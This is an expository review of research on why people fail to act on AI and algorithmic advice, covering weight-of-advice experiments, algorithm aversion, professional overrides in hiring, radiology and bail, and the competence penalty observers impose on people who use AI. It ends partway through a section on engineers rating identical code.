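# Social status costs as a barrier to acting on AI advice

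## How advice-taking is measured and what counts as a status cost

A status cost of taking advice is the respect and deference from others that a person loses, or expects to lose, by asking for advice, following it or being seen to follow it. Doctors who change a diagnosis at a program's suggestion, for example, may improve the diagnosis but lose some of their colleagues' respect. If they expect to lose enough respect, they may reject advice they believe is good.

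AI systems now advise people on medical, financial and administrative decisions, but that advice improves a decision only if someone acts on it. Psychologists, economists and management scholars have studied why people often do not act on advice, mostly using advice from other people. This older work provides a baseline for how much advice people reject when status is not at stake. Researchers need that baseline before they can blame status when people reject an AI system's advice.

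### The judge–adviser experiment

Most laboratory work on advice uses a design called the judge–adviser system. A participant, called the "judge", makes a numerical estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then makes a final one, sometimes with a payment for accuracy. The adviser can be a fellow participant, an expert, a group or an algorithm.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 undergraduates for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw each question again, next to their own first answer and the answer of an adviser identified only by a letter. A computer drew the advice at random from a pool of 50 answers from an earlier study. Each final answer with a smaller than average error earned a one-shekel bonus, so the students had a reason to use the advice well.

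The usual measure of what they did with it is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person first estimates 100, receives advice of 160 and settles on 118. They have moved 18 of the 60 units between their first estimate and the advice, so the weight is 18/60, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway towards it, and 1 means they adopted it in full.

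The same average weight can result from very different behaviour. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 studies with a model that separates declining advice, adopting it and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. The formula also measures only changes in a person's best guess. Advice can change how sure people are of their guess without changing the guess itself, a distinction that Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) draw in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*. The formula does not apply when the task is a choice between options. For those tasks, studies of AI advice usually report AI reliance, the share of answers that people change to match the AI's recommendation.

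### What people lose by favouring their own estimate

Averaging two estimates usually reduces error. If the estimates are again 100 and 160 and the true value is 140, the first estimate misses by 40 and the advice by 20, an average miss of 30. The midpoint, 130, misses by only 10 because one estimate is too low and the other too high, so their errors partly cancel. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call this bracketing. If the true value is 180 instead, both estimates are too low, by 80 and 20, and the midpoint misses by 50, exactly the average of the two errors. So the midpoint's error is never larger than the average error of the two estimates, and it is smaller whenever they bracket the truth. The better of the two estimates can still be more accurate than the midpoint, but the judge would have to know which one that is.

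Larrick and Soll found that many people mistakenly believe an average of two judgments is no more accurate than the average judge. Two estimates are more likely to bracket the truth, with one too high and the other too low, when the two people's errors are independent, as *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds* points out. A second opinion from someone with the same blind spots is therefore worth less. The first extra opinion is also the most valuable. In Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Jack Soll says that adding a second person helps about as much as going from 10 people to 50.

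Yaniv's students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5, although their advisers were on average slightly more accurate than they were. Psychologists call this tendency egocentric discounting. The advice still reduced the students' average error from 56.2 years to 44.8. Yaniv used the correct answers to calculate that the best average weight was 0.44. Raising every weight by 0.17 would have reduced the students' error by only another 3 to 6 percent, a difference too small to be statistically significant, so most of the benefit came from giving the advice any weight at all.

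That result depends on advisers who are about as good as the judge. If two estimates have independent errors and no systematic bias, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

best weight = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + adviser's error variance)

With equal variances, this gives a weight of 0.5. If the adviser's typical error is half the judge's, the judge's variance is four times the adviser's and the best weight is 0.8. A judge who gives that adviser a weight of only 0.3 cuts their own typical error by about 28 percent, while a weight of 0.8 would cut it by about 55 percent. Discounting advice is therefore a small mistake when the adviser is as accurate as the judge, but a large one when the adviser is much more accurate, which is the case that matters most for a capable AI system.

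People discount advice from partners they work with, too. Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011), in *Two to Tango*, put 66 Israeli business students in pairs and had them estimate figures such as a family's monthly spending on food. After seeing their partner's number, the students moved on average 30.4 percent of the way toward it. Accuracy improved mainly in pairs whose estimates fell on either side of the truth. This is most likely when partners disagree widely, but the further apart two partners were on an item, the more likely each was to favour their own figure. In a second study, pairs who learned the correct answer after every question moved 27.5 percent of the way, almost the same as the 26.6 percent for pairs without feedback.

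A weight below 0.5 is not by itself evidence of a status cost, because people can discount advice without worrying about status. Yaniv argues that they do so because they know the reasons behind their own estimate but cannot see the adviser's. The better-informed half of the students, who presumably had more reasons to recall, gave advice a weight of 0.20, against 0.33 for the rest. Minson and colleagues attribute discounting to "naïve realism", people's belief that they see things as they are and that anyone who disagrees must be biased or mistaken. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends discounting as sensible caution, since too much trust can end very badly outside the laboratory. Holding power also lowers advice-taking, an effect that *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) attributes largely to confidence.

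### How much the adviser's apparent quality explains

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest estimate of how much weight people give to advice. It pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39 (95 percent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). The true figure may be lower, because statistical checks pointed to publication bias and because researchers usually record a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average.

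Bailey and colleagues then tested what changes the weight people give to advice. People moved 32 percent of the way toward the advice when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral, and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. In a joint model that also included payment for accuracy and the uncertainty of the question, only these signs of quality independently predicted the weight. The judges' age and gender, and the individualism of their country, did not predict it.

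This is strong evidence against any claim that people do not care whether advice is right. They respond to what they are told about its quality, so a theory of status costs has to explain behaviour that this response does not account for. But the finding concerns apparent quality. Bailey and colleagues left the advice's actual accuracy out of the joint model because they could code it for only 35 percent of the effect sizes, so the comparison cannot show that people respond only to apparent quality.

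The meta-analysis also can't show that status is unimportant, because the experiments gave it almost no chance to affect participants. The judge and the adviser communicated by computer in 111 of the 129 samples and met face to face in only two, and most of the studies kept them anonymous. A participant who adopts a stranger's guess about a rental price has no reputation to lose. Rader, Larrick and Soll (2017), in *Advice as a form of social influence*, had already urged researchers to look at normative motives (the wish for approval or the fear of disapproval) as well as the wish to be right. Bailey and colleagues see a possible trace of such motives in one result. When the adviser was described neutrally, people moved 55 percent of the way toward the advice on subjective or uncertain questions and 35 percent on objective ones. This is weak evidence, because uncertainty alone would produce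 the same pattern.

### Status, power, image and identity

Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, define status as the respect or admiration that others have for a person, and power as control over resources that others value, such as budgets or promotions. Each can lead to the other. Colleagues may entrust a budget to someone they respect, and controlling the budget may earn that person more respect. Unlike power, though, status exists only in the eyes of other people, so an achievement that nobody notices does not change it. The same should hold for advice that nobody saw the person take. In groups with a task to do, members base respect on judgments of competence, and asking for help or changing an answer can directly affect those judgments.

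Image concern is a person's concern about what others will infer from what they see the person do. Bursztyn and Jensen (2017), in *Social Image and Economic Behavior in the Field*, adapt a model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole and write the value of an image as a product of three terms:

image value = λ × E(ω) × Pr(desirable type | action)

The "type" is whatever trait the audience cares about, for example competence. The last term is the probability that the audience assigns to the person's being competent after seeing what the person did. E(ω) is how desirable the person expects the audience to find competence, and λ is how much the person cares about being seen that way by this audience. The status cost of following advice is the drop in image value compared with ignoring it:

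status cost = λ × E(ω) × [Pr(competent | ignores advice) − Pr(competent | follows advice)]

A person who weighs the expected gain from a better answer against the status cost will follow advice when the gain is larger. The cost is zero if nobody can observe the choice or if the person does not care what observers think. It becomes a gain if observers think better of people who take advice. For example, Yaniv cites research on accountants who seek advice on complex audits partly to present themselves well and to justify their decisions.

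Whether a person loses status by consulting an AI system or by not consulting one depends partly on the group norm, meaning what members of the group do or what they think members ought to do. Hospital departments, for example, might differ on whether checking with an AI system shows diligence or weakness.

Identity is harder to define. Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, distinguish two meanings of the word in economics: membership of a group whose norms carry rewards and penalties, and self-image, a set of beliefs about one's own traits, values, goals and ties. Self-image can shape choices that nobody else will see. A radiologist who thinks of herself as someone who reads scans unaided may resist a program's advice even when no colleague would know, because she is protecting her opinion of herself rather than her standing with them.

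### Where the cost arises, and how to test for it

A status cost can arise at three points. Consider a budget officer who has to forecast next year's spending and has access to an AI system:

- Asking. If colleagues notice the question, they may conclude that the officer does not know the answer. The standard experiment misses this cost almost entirely, because the advice arrives unrequested. Fewer than 5 percent of the studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled examined advice that judges could choose whether to receive.
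- Following. The officer may already have defended a figure in a meeting. To adopt a different one is to back down in front of everyone who heard the first, even if none of them knows where the new figure came from.
- Being seen to have followed. Colleagues may learn later, from a disclosure or a record, that the figure came from the AI system, and give the system the credit for it.

At each point, doubt about the system's accuracy could cause the same reluctance. Such doubt is a standard explanation of algorithm aversion, the tendency to give an algorithm's advice less weight than equally good human advice. Researchers can separate status costs from doubt about accuracy by holding the advice and its accuracy fixed, changing only who is watching or who is speaking, and seeing whether behaviour changes.

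For *How Does Peer Pressure Affect Educational Investments?*, Bursztyn and Jensen ran a test of this kind in American schools, offering 11th-grade students free access to an online course for the SAT, a college admission test. The sign-up sheets differed only in how strongly they stressed that classmates would not learn of the decision. In non-honors classes, the sign-up rate was 11 percentage points lower when the decision was public, but in honors classes making it public made no difference. Both sheets offered the same course, so its quality cannot explain the gap.

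The test can mislead if privacy changes something else. Bursztyn and Jensen give the example of food assistance in the United States, where a switch from paper stamps to electronic cards made the benefit less visible but also easier to use. People who can watch each other may also learn from what others choose, or may dislike being observed. Changing the speaker can mislead too, because people often revise their view of how accurate advice is when they hear that it comes from an expert or a machine. Experimenters therefore have to show the same track record for both speakers or measure how accurate participants believe each one to be. Comparing public and private choices also misses the effect of self-image, which can lower the weight of advice in both conditions and is then subtracted out.

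## How much of the resistance to algorithms is doubt about their accuracy

People may reject an algorithm's advice because they think it is wrong, overrate their own judgment, misjudge how much the advice should change their view, or have information that the algorithm lacks. These simpler explanations apply even when nobody else sees the decision, so researchers should attribute to status costs only the resistance that these explanations cannot account for.

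Resistance to algorithms is much older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared human forecasters with statistical formulas on outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found the formulas did better. Grove and others pooled 136 studies in 2000 and put the formulas' average advantage at 10 percent. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey review this history in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) and note that experts and laypeople still often choose the inferior human forecaster.

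Clinical psychologists reacted to Meehl's work with disbelief, and researchers have repeated similar anecdotes ever since. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that decades passed before anyone tested this supposed mistrust. The anecdotes also don't show what caused the resistance, because a clinician who learns that a formula beats clinical judgment has a reputation to protect but may also sincerely doubt that a formula can do the job.

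### After people see an algorithm err

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies in which people had to bet on either a human forecaster or a statistical model. In one, 361 participants played a university admissions officer and used application data, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast how past MBA students had ranked in their class. The model used the same data. Before betting, some participants watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then bet on either the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students, and earned $1 for each chosen forecast within five percentiles of the true rank.

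The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies. Human forecasters made 15 to 29 percent more error on the MBA task, and 90 to 97 percent more on ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. The 741 people who saw both kinds of forecast were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83 percent of them had seen it outperform the human. Seeing a human forecaster make larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

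Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In the MBA study, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen it perform and 2.6 among those who had. Confidence in their own forecasts hardly differed between the two groups.

Inflated expectations may partly explain why people forgive a model's errors less readily than their own, but they cannot explain all of it. Before any feedback, participants in one airline study expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true figure was 6. They also overestimated themselves, expecting 17 when the true figure was about 2, yet they forgave their own errors. Participants also rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If that were true, forgiving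 a person would make some sense, because the person might not repeat the error while a fixed formula would. This belief concerns future accuracy and does not depend on whether anyone is watching.

Dietvorst and colleagues did not test an algorithm many times more accurate than the human it was compared with. They presume that people would keep using a good enough algorithm even after seeing it fail, but they do not know how good it would have to be.

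### Before people see any errors

Logg and colleagues tested whether people give the same advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. They used the judge–adviser design and changed only the label on the advice. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164) and guessed again. Participants who believed the estimate came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 among those who believed it came from other people.

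Labelling advice as coming from an algorithm also raised the weight people gave it, from 0.21 to 0.37 when they forecast songs' chart positions and from 0.26 to 0.38 when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

These findings are consistent with those of Dietvorst and colleagues. Logg's participants never learned how the algorithm had performed, and the participants in Dietvorst's studies who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. Together the two papers suggest that people start out with a fairly favourable view of algorithms but become much less willing to use them after seeing them make mistakes.

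People can also show algorithm appreciation, preferring an algorithm's advice to a person's, and still seriously under-use it. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 participants that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's advice from 314 people's estimates. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. The best weight is about 0.5 for one adviser who is as accurate as the participant, and close to 1 for an average of 314 estimates. Participants therefore gave both kinds of advice too little weight, and the shortfall was larger for the algorithm.

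The most suggestive result for a theory of status comes from comparing professionals with the public. Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors. The questions covered the photograph, Tesla's car deliveries, sanctions over a cyber attack, and Brexit. Members of the public gave more weight to the algorithm than to human advisers. The professionals heavily discounted both kinds of advice, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

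The experiment did not test whether the experts were guarding their standing, though that could explain the result. The professionals answered an online survey, and Logg and colleagues did not vary who would see the answers. They attribute the result to experts' reluctance to take any advice, which fits the wider evidence on overconfidence. The two groups also differed in other ways, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men and the professionals were older on average.

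The accuracy penalty is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only three forecasts. Logg and colleagues scored these with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a fully confident forecast that turns out wrong. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on Brexit, but 1.55 on the cyber sanctions, because it gave a 12 percent chance to an event that happened. Someone who copied the advice on all three would have averaged 0.68, which is worse than the 0.5 they would have scored by answering "50 percent" every time.

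### Capability and personal treatment

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Jackson Lu of MIT and seven co-authors, tries to reconcile the conflicting results. It pools 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The paper proposes that people judge whether AI is more capable than humans at a task and whether the task calls for personal treatment. It predicts that they will prefer AI only when they consider it more capable and see no need for personal treatment.

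The data fit this account on average. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations (d = 0.27). Where either condition failed, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations (d = −0.50). According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for tasks such as detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, and to resist it for tasks such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnoses.

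When AI seemed capable but the task seemed personal, people still preferred humans (d = −0.43), according to a check in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* that left out eight outliers. Results varied widely within each group. Even for impersonal tasks at which AI seemed capable, the range expected to contain 80 percent of new results ran from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new study of such a task could find mild aversion.

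Most of this explanation is about accuracy. People who believe a human is more capable can reasonably prefer one, even if that belief is wrong. The wish for personal treatment is also partly about accuracy, because a patient with an unusual history has reason to doubt advice based on typical patients. But Lu also attributes that wish to people's desire to see themselves as unique, which is closer to a concern about self-image. The meta-analysis cannot show how much of the effect comes from this desire.

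The studies in the meta-analysis date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a capable chatbot, and beliefs about what AI can do have probably shifted since. If people now think AI is better at more tasks, the framework predicts less aversion where personal treatment seems unnecessary and continued aversion where it seems important.

Another meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found no significant preference between human and AI advice among people who only evaluated it. People who had to decide whether to follow the advice generally preferred a human adviser, though less so when the decision had little personal relevance. *AI aversion or appreciation?* similarly found that appreciation was stronger in what people said about AI than in what they did.

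Status costs could explain this gap, but so could doubt about accuracy. Only someone who follows advice can lose standing by following it. That person also bears the consequences if the advice is bad, so the same small doubt about accuracy matters more to a decision-maker than to a bystander.

### Experiments with language models

People may also draw the wrong conclusions from an AI system's mistakes. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge AI as they would judge a person. Someone who fails an easy sum is probably bad at mathematics, so people treat an AI system's failure on an easy problem as strong evidence that it is too. This inference can be wrong for AI. ChatGPT 3.5 correctly answered 82 percent of 414 school mathematics problems, compared with 67 percent for the average person, and its success on a problem was not correlated with how hard people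 found it.

Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard, and they lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

Dreyfuss and Raux then tested real use with a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its actual mistakes. Half saw mistakes that a person might plausibly make, and half saw equally useless answers that no sensible person would give. The parents then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles. Of those who had seen plausible mistakes, 49 percent chose the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of the others. Few parents went on to use it, but those who had seen plausible mistakes were still more likely to do so, at 3.3 percent compared with 1.3 percent.

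This fits what Dietvorst and colleagues found and adds a reason for it. An algorithm can be more accurate than a person and still make errors that look stupid, and people judge the rest of its work by those errors. The same habit can also lead people to trust an AI too much. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 34 percent of participants who worked with a humanlike AI gave it every task, including easy ones that people did better, compared with 15 percent when the AI appeared as a plain "black box".

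Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, measured how much AI advice changes people's choices when no human adviser is available. They asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a conservative one from GPT-4o, and could revise their own. About 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the final portfolios. Of the participants, 81 percent revised, and those who did moved about halfway to the recommended portfolio.

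That 37 percent is close to the average weight of advice of 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found across advice-taking studies, though it is not quite the same measure. People seem to have treated the AI much as they treat other advisers. Choi and colleagues also gave half of the participants a short explanation of the recommended portfolio, and it made no detectable difference. This counts a little against Yaniv's idea that people discount advice because they cannot see the adviser's reasons, although one short paragraph is a modest test. The discounting was also not clearly a mistake, because pension choices have no single right answer and following the advice changed how much risk people took without detectably improving their return for that risk.

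Both papers are recent, but newer models have long overtaken the ones they tested. Choi and colleagues ran their experiment in spring 2024. They cite a 2026 paper by Balakrishnan and others, which found that the weight people give to an algorithm's prediction depends only weakly on how informative it is compared with their own forecast. If that holds generally, people will not automatically give much more weight to predictions from better models.

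### Overrides in hiring, radiology and bail

Experiments with hypothetical pensions or airline rankings do not show whether professionals under-use algorithms in their own work. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. An algorithm scored each applicant green, yellow or red, and 445 hiring managers could follow the score or ignore it. The researchers measured success mainly by how long a new worker stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and firms paid for several weeks of training.

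The hiring test helped less at locations where managers overrode it more often. Workers hired with testing stayed about 26 percent longer at locations with an average override rate, but only about 9 percent longer at locations one standard deviation above that rate. Individual managers who overrode the test more often also hired people who left sooner, even when Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants.

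These managers do not seem to have known anything useful that the test did not measure. Hoffman and colleagues checked by looking at applicants whom a manager had passed over in one month and hired in a later one. If the managers had good private information, the workers hired as exceptions should have stayed longer than those passed over. Instead, the passed-over green applicants stayed about 14 percent longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. They stayed only 4 percent longer than yellow applicants hired ahead of them, a difference too imprecise to mean much. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive workers either.

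Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. The main weakness is that the data record hires but not offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green one had declined would look like a case of a manager overruling the test. But the result held in applicant pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The study measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions shrank the average gap between the radiologists' assessments and the AI's by 18 percent,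 but did not make the assessments more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this as poor updating. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would follow Bayes' rule:

log odds after seeing the AI = log odds from own reading + log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction, given own reading)

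The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the AI's prediction is when the patient has the condition than when the patient does not, among X-rays that the radiologist already reads the same way. In the model that best fits the data, radiologists depart from this rule in two ways. They give the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both come from the same image.

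Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds and sees a shadow that raises the odds of disease to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. An AI that detects only the same shadow also reports 75 percent. Its prediction adds no information, so the right answer is still 75 percent. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 3 again and gets 9 to 1, or 90 percent. One who gives it half the weight of independent evidence gets about 84 percent, which is closer to the right answer. In a case like this, persuading the radiologist to rely more on the AI would make the diagnosis worse.

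Simple distrust is an unlikely explanation, since only 16 percent of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate and 13 percent thought it was unlikely to help in practice. Fear of colleagues' judgment is also a poor explanation, because the participants worked remotely through an online interface. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a wrong idea of how the AI works.

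Bail judges have wide discretion over decisions with real consequences. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large American city where an algorithm recommends whether to release or detain each defendant before trial. By law, judges there may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested for a new crime. They overrode about 12 percent of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain.

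Judging those overrides is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues relied on the court assigning cases to judges almost at random. Lenient judges release defendants whom strict judges would detain, so their cases help to show how such defendants behave. This let the researchers estimate how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, with the same share of defendants released as under each judge. Holding that share fixed matters because a judge who is more lenient than the algorithm's designers has a different preference but does not necessarily predict misconduct less accurately.

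On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues attribute most of the damage to noise and overreaction. The weaker judges gave too much weight to poor predictors such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release was arrested for a serious violent offence.

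### When overriding is right

The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They had much the same information as their colleagues and overrode the algorithm about as often, for similar defendants, so neither caution nor independence explains their success. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the algorithm used. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

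Overriding an algorithm therefore improves a prediction when the person has, and can properly weigh, relevant information that the algorithm lacks. The radiologists had such information in the patients' clinical histories. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that an ideal combination of human and AI evidence would have beaten 86 percent of radiologists, while the AI alone would have beaten 78 percent. Because the radiologists could not combine the evidence well, the researchers recommend giving most cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and seldom to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

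Overriding can also be right when the algorithm predicts something other than what the decision-maker should care about. Hoffman and colleagues checked productivity because a manager might sensibly accept employees who leave sooner if they do better work. The bail study avoids most of this problem because the law gives judges a single aim. In sentencing, judges may pursue several aims, so it is much harder to call a departure from a risk score a mistake.

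It is hard to know in advance whose overrides to trust. The best bail judges resembled the others in demographics, political affiliation and experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Judges can't infer from their confidence alone that they belong to the 10 percent. An organisation can find out who does only by recording overrides and comparing their results with what the algorithm would have achieved.

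### What these explanations leave over

Stated beliefs about accuracy do not explain all the resistance, even in anonymous experiments. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose to bet on the human. Seeing the model err also made people less likely to choose it than their stated confidence would predict. The studies measured confidence on a coarse five-point scale, so some of this resistance could be doubt that the scale missed.

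The human forecaster's identity mattered too. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with people who had seen no past performance. In one group, 88 percent chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, while in the other only 66 percent chose it over their own, although average confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups. Part of the gap is ordinary overconfidence, because participants trusted their own estimates more than a stranger's. But on average they still trusted the algorithm more than themselves, and a third chose their own estimate anyway. Dietvorst and colleagues saw a similar pattern and suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace.

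Attachment to one's own judgment could come from self-image or from a wish for control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people use imperfect algorithms more when they can modify the forecasts even slightly. People may also resist algorithms because they fear for their jobs. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found more appreciation of AI in countries with low unemployment, and Lu suggests that people who worry about being replaced are less likely to embrace AI. None of these motives is itself a status cost, because none depends on what other people think.

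Some evidence from the courts points to motives that do depend on other people. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright considers this consistent with judges facing less liability for a mistake when an algorithm had recommended the decision. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that bail judges are also more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before an election. In both cases, concern about blame would push judges towards the algorithm, the opposite of what a status cost of following advice would do.

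The main studies cannot be used to estimate the size of a status cost, because none of them held the advice fixed and varied who would see the person's response to it. The laboratory experiments had no meaningful audience, so any aversion they found must have other causes. The meta-analysis compared studies by design, type of AI, sample and country, but not by whether anyone was watching the participants.

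The managers and judges in the hiring and bail studies had reputations, but the researchers had no measure of how much reputation affected their decisions. In Hoffman and colleagues' model, a manager is "biased" if their preferences differ from the firm's. This includes both a manager who overrides the test to look like a good judge of people and one who favours applicants with a similar background. A firm could distinguish between these motives by keeping the test and the applicants the same and varying only whether a manager's superiors learn which hires went against the score.

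## How people judge those who rely on AI

A manager who follows an algorithm's advice has good reason to worry about status only if colleagues or superiors think less of people who do so. Researchers have tested this by asking people to rate a worker and varying only whether the worker used AI. Most of these experiments find a competence penalty, meaning that workers who use AI are rated as less able even when their work is equally good. The penalty appears among engineers and clinicians as well as the general public. The experiments differ more on how large it is and who imposes it.

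### The observer's inference

Observers can rarely see a person's ability directly, so they infer it from the quality of the person's work. If they learn that an AI system helped, they credit part of the work to the AI and lower their estimate of the person's ability or effort. A good result takes less skill and effort with AI, so it reveals less about the person who produced it. Reif, Larrick and Soll, in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, call this problem "attributional ambiguity".

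A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of a firm's engineers are skilled. Without AI, skilled engineers write good code 90 percent of the time and unskilled ones 30 percent. By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees good code should put the chance that its author is skilled at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75 percent. With AI, skilled engineers write good code 95 percent of the time and unskilled ones 80 percent. The observer should now put the chance at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.8), or 54 percent. The estimate is 21 points lower even though the code is no worse and the observer has reasoned correctly.

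This discounting cannot push the estimate below 50 percent, where the observer started, because skilled engineers are still slightly more likely to produce good code with AI. But the estimate can fall below 50 percent if the observer also treats the choice to use AI as evidence of skill. If the observer knows that 60 percent of unskilled engineers use AI but only 40 percent of skilled ones do, the chance that the author is skilled falls to 44 percent for good code written with AI and rises to 82 percent for good code written without it.

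Both inferences can be sound. An examiner who wants to know what a student can do alone should give less credit for an essay that AI helped to write. But an employer whose staff will use AI every day should care mainly about how good their work with it is. Unaided skill still matters, because someone has to catch the AI's mistakes. The second inference also fails where everyone has to use the same tool, because using it doesn't show who needed help. Observers can also be wrong about the facts, such as how much of the work the AI did.

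### Employees and job candidates

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. In one experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source, or no help (described in Dolan, 2025, *People who use AI may pay a social price*). They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than both other groups. The penalty appeared across 384 versions of the description, regardless of the employee's age, gender or occupation.

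Good work is weaker evidence of a person's own qualities when they had help of any kind. But participants judged AI users more harshly than people who had other help, so they were not simply penalising people for needing assistance. They may have assumed that AI does more of the work than a colleague would, or that lazy people are more likely to use it. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

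People rating an imaginary employee have no stake in judging accurately, so another experiment added a financial incentive. First, 801 people completed a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Then 1,718 others acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to favour candidates who did not use it either, while managers who used AI often were more likely to choose the daily users.

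In the last experiment, the penalty disappeared when the tasks were digital. The 1,006 participants rated candidates for manual tasks, such as writing notes by hand, or digital ones, such as sending personalised emails. Some candidates regularly used AI and others used ordinary software such as Microsoft Office. Participants who did not use AI were more likely to see the AI users as lazy and therefore as a worse fit, especially for the manual tasks. For the digital tasks, AI users even seemed slightly better suited. This makes sense because AI is no use for writing notes by hand, so participants could treat a candidate's AI use only as a sign of character.

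The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that the kind of task also mattered. People who used AI for personal messages seemed less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, even if they finished the message themselves and were honest about using AI. Using AI to write code or organise a schedule attracted far less criticism. Part of the value of a personal message is the effort behind it, so AI help can make the message worth less even when it improves the wording.

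### Identical code

Engineers lose some standing when they use AI for code. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code, supposedly written by another engineer either with or without AI. Those who believed the engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9 percent lower on average.

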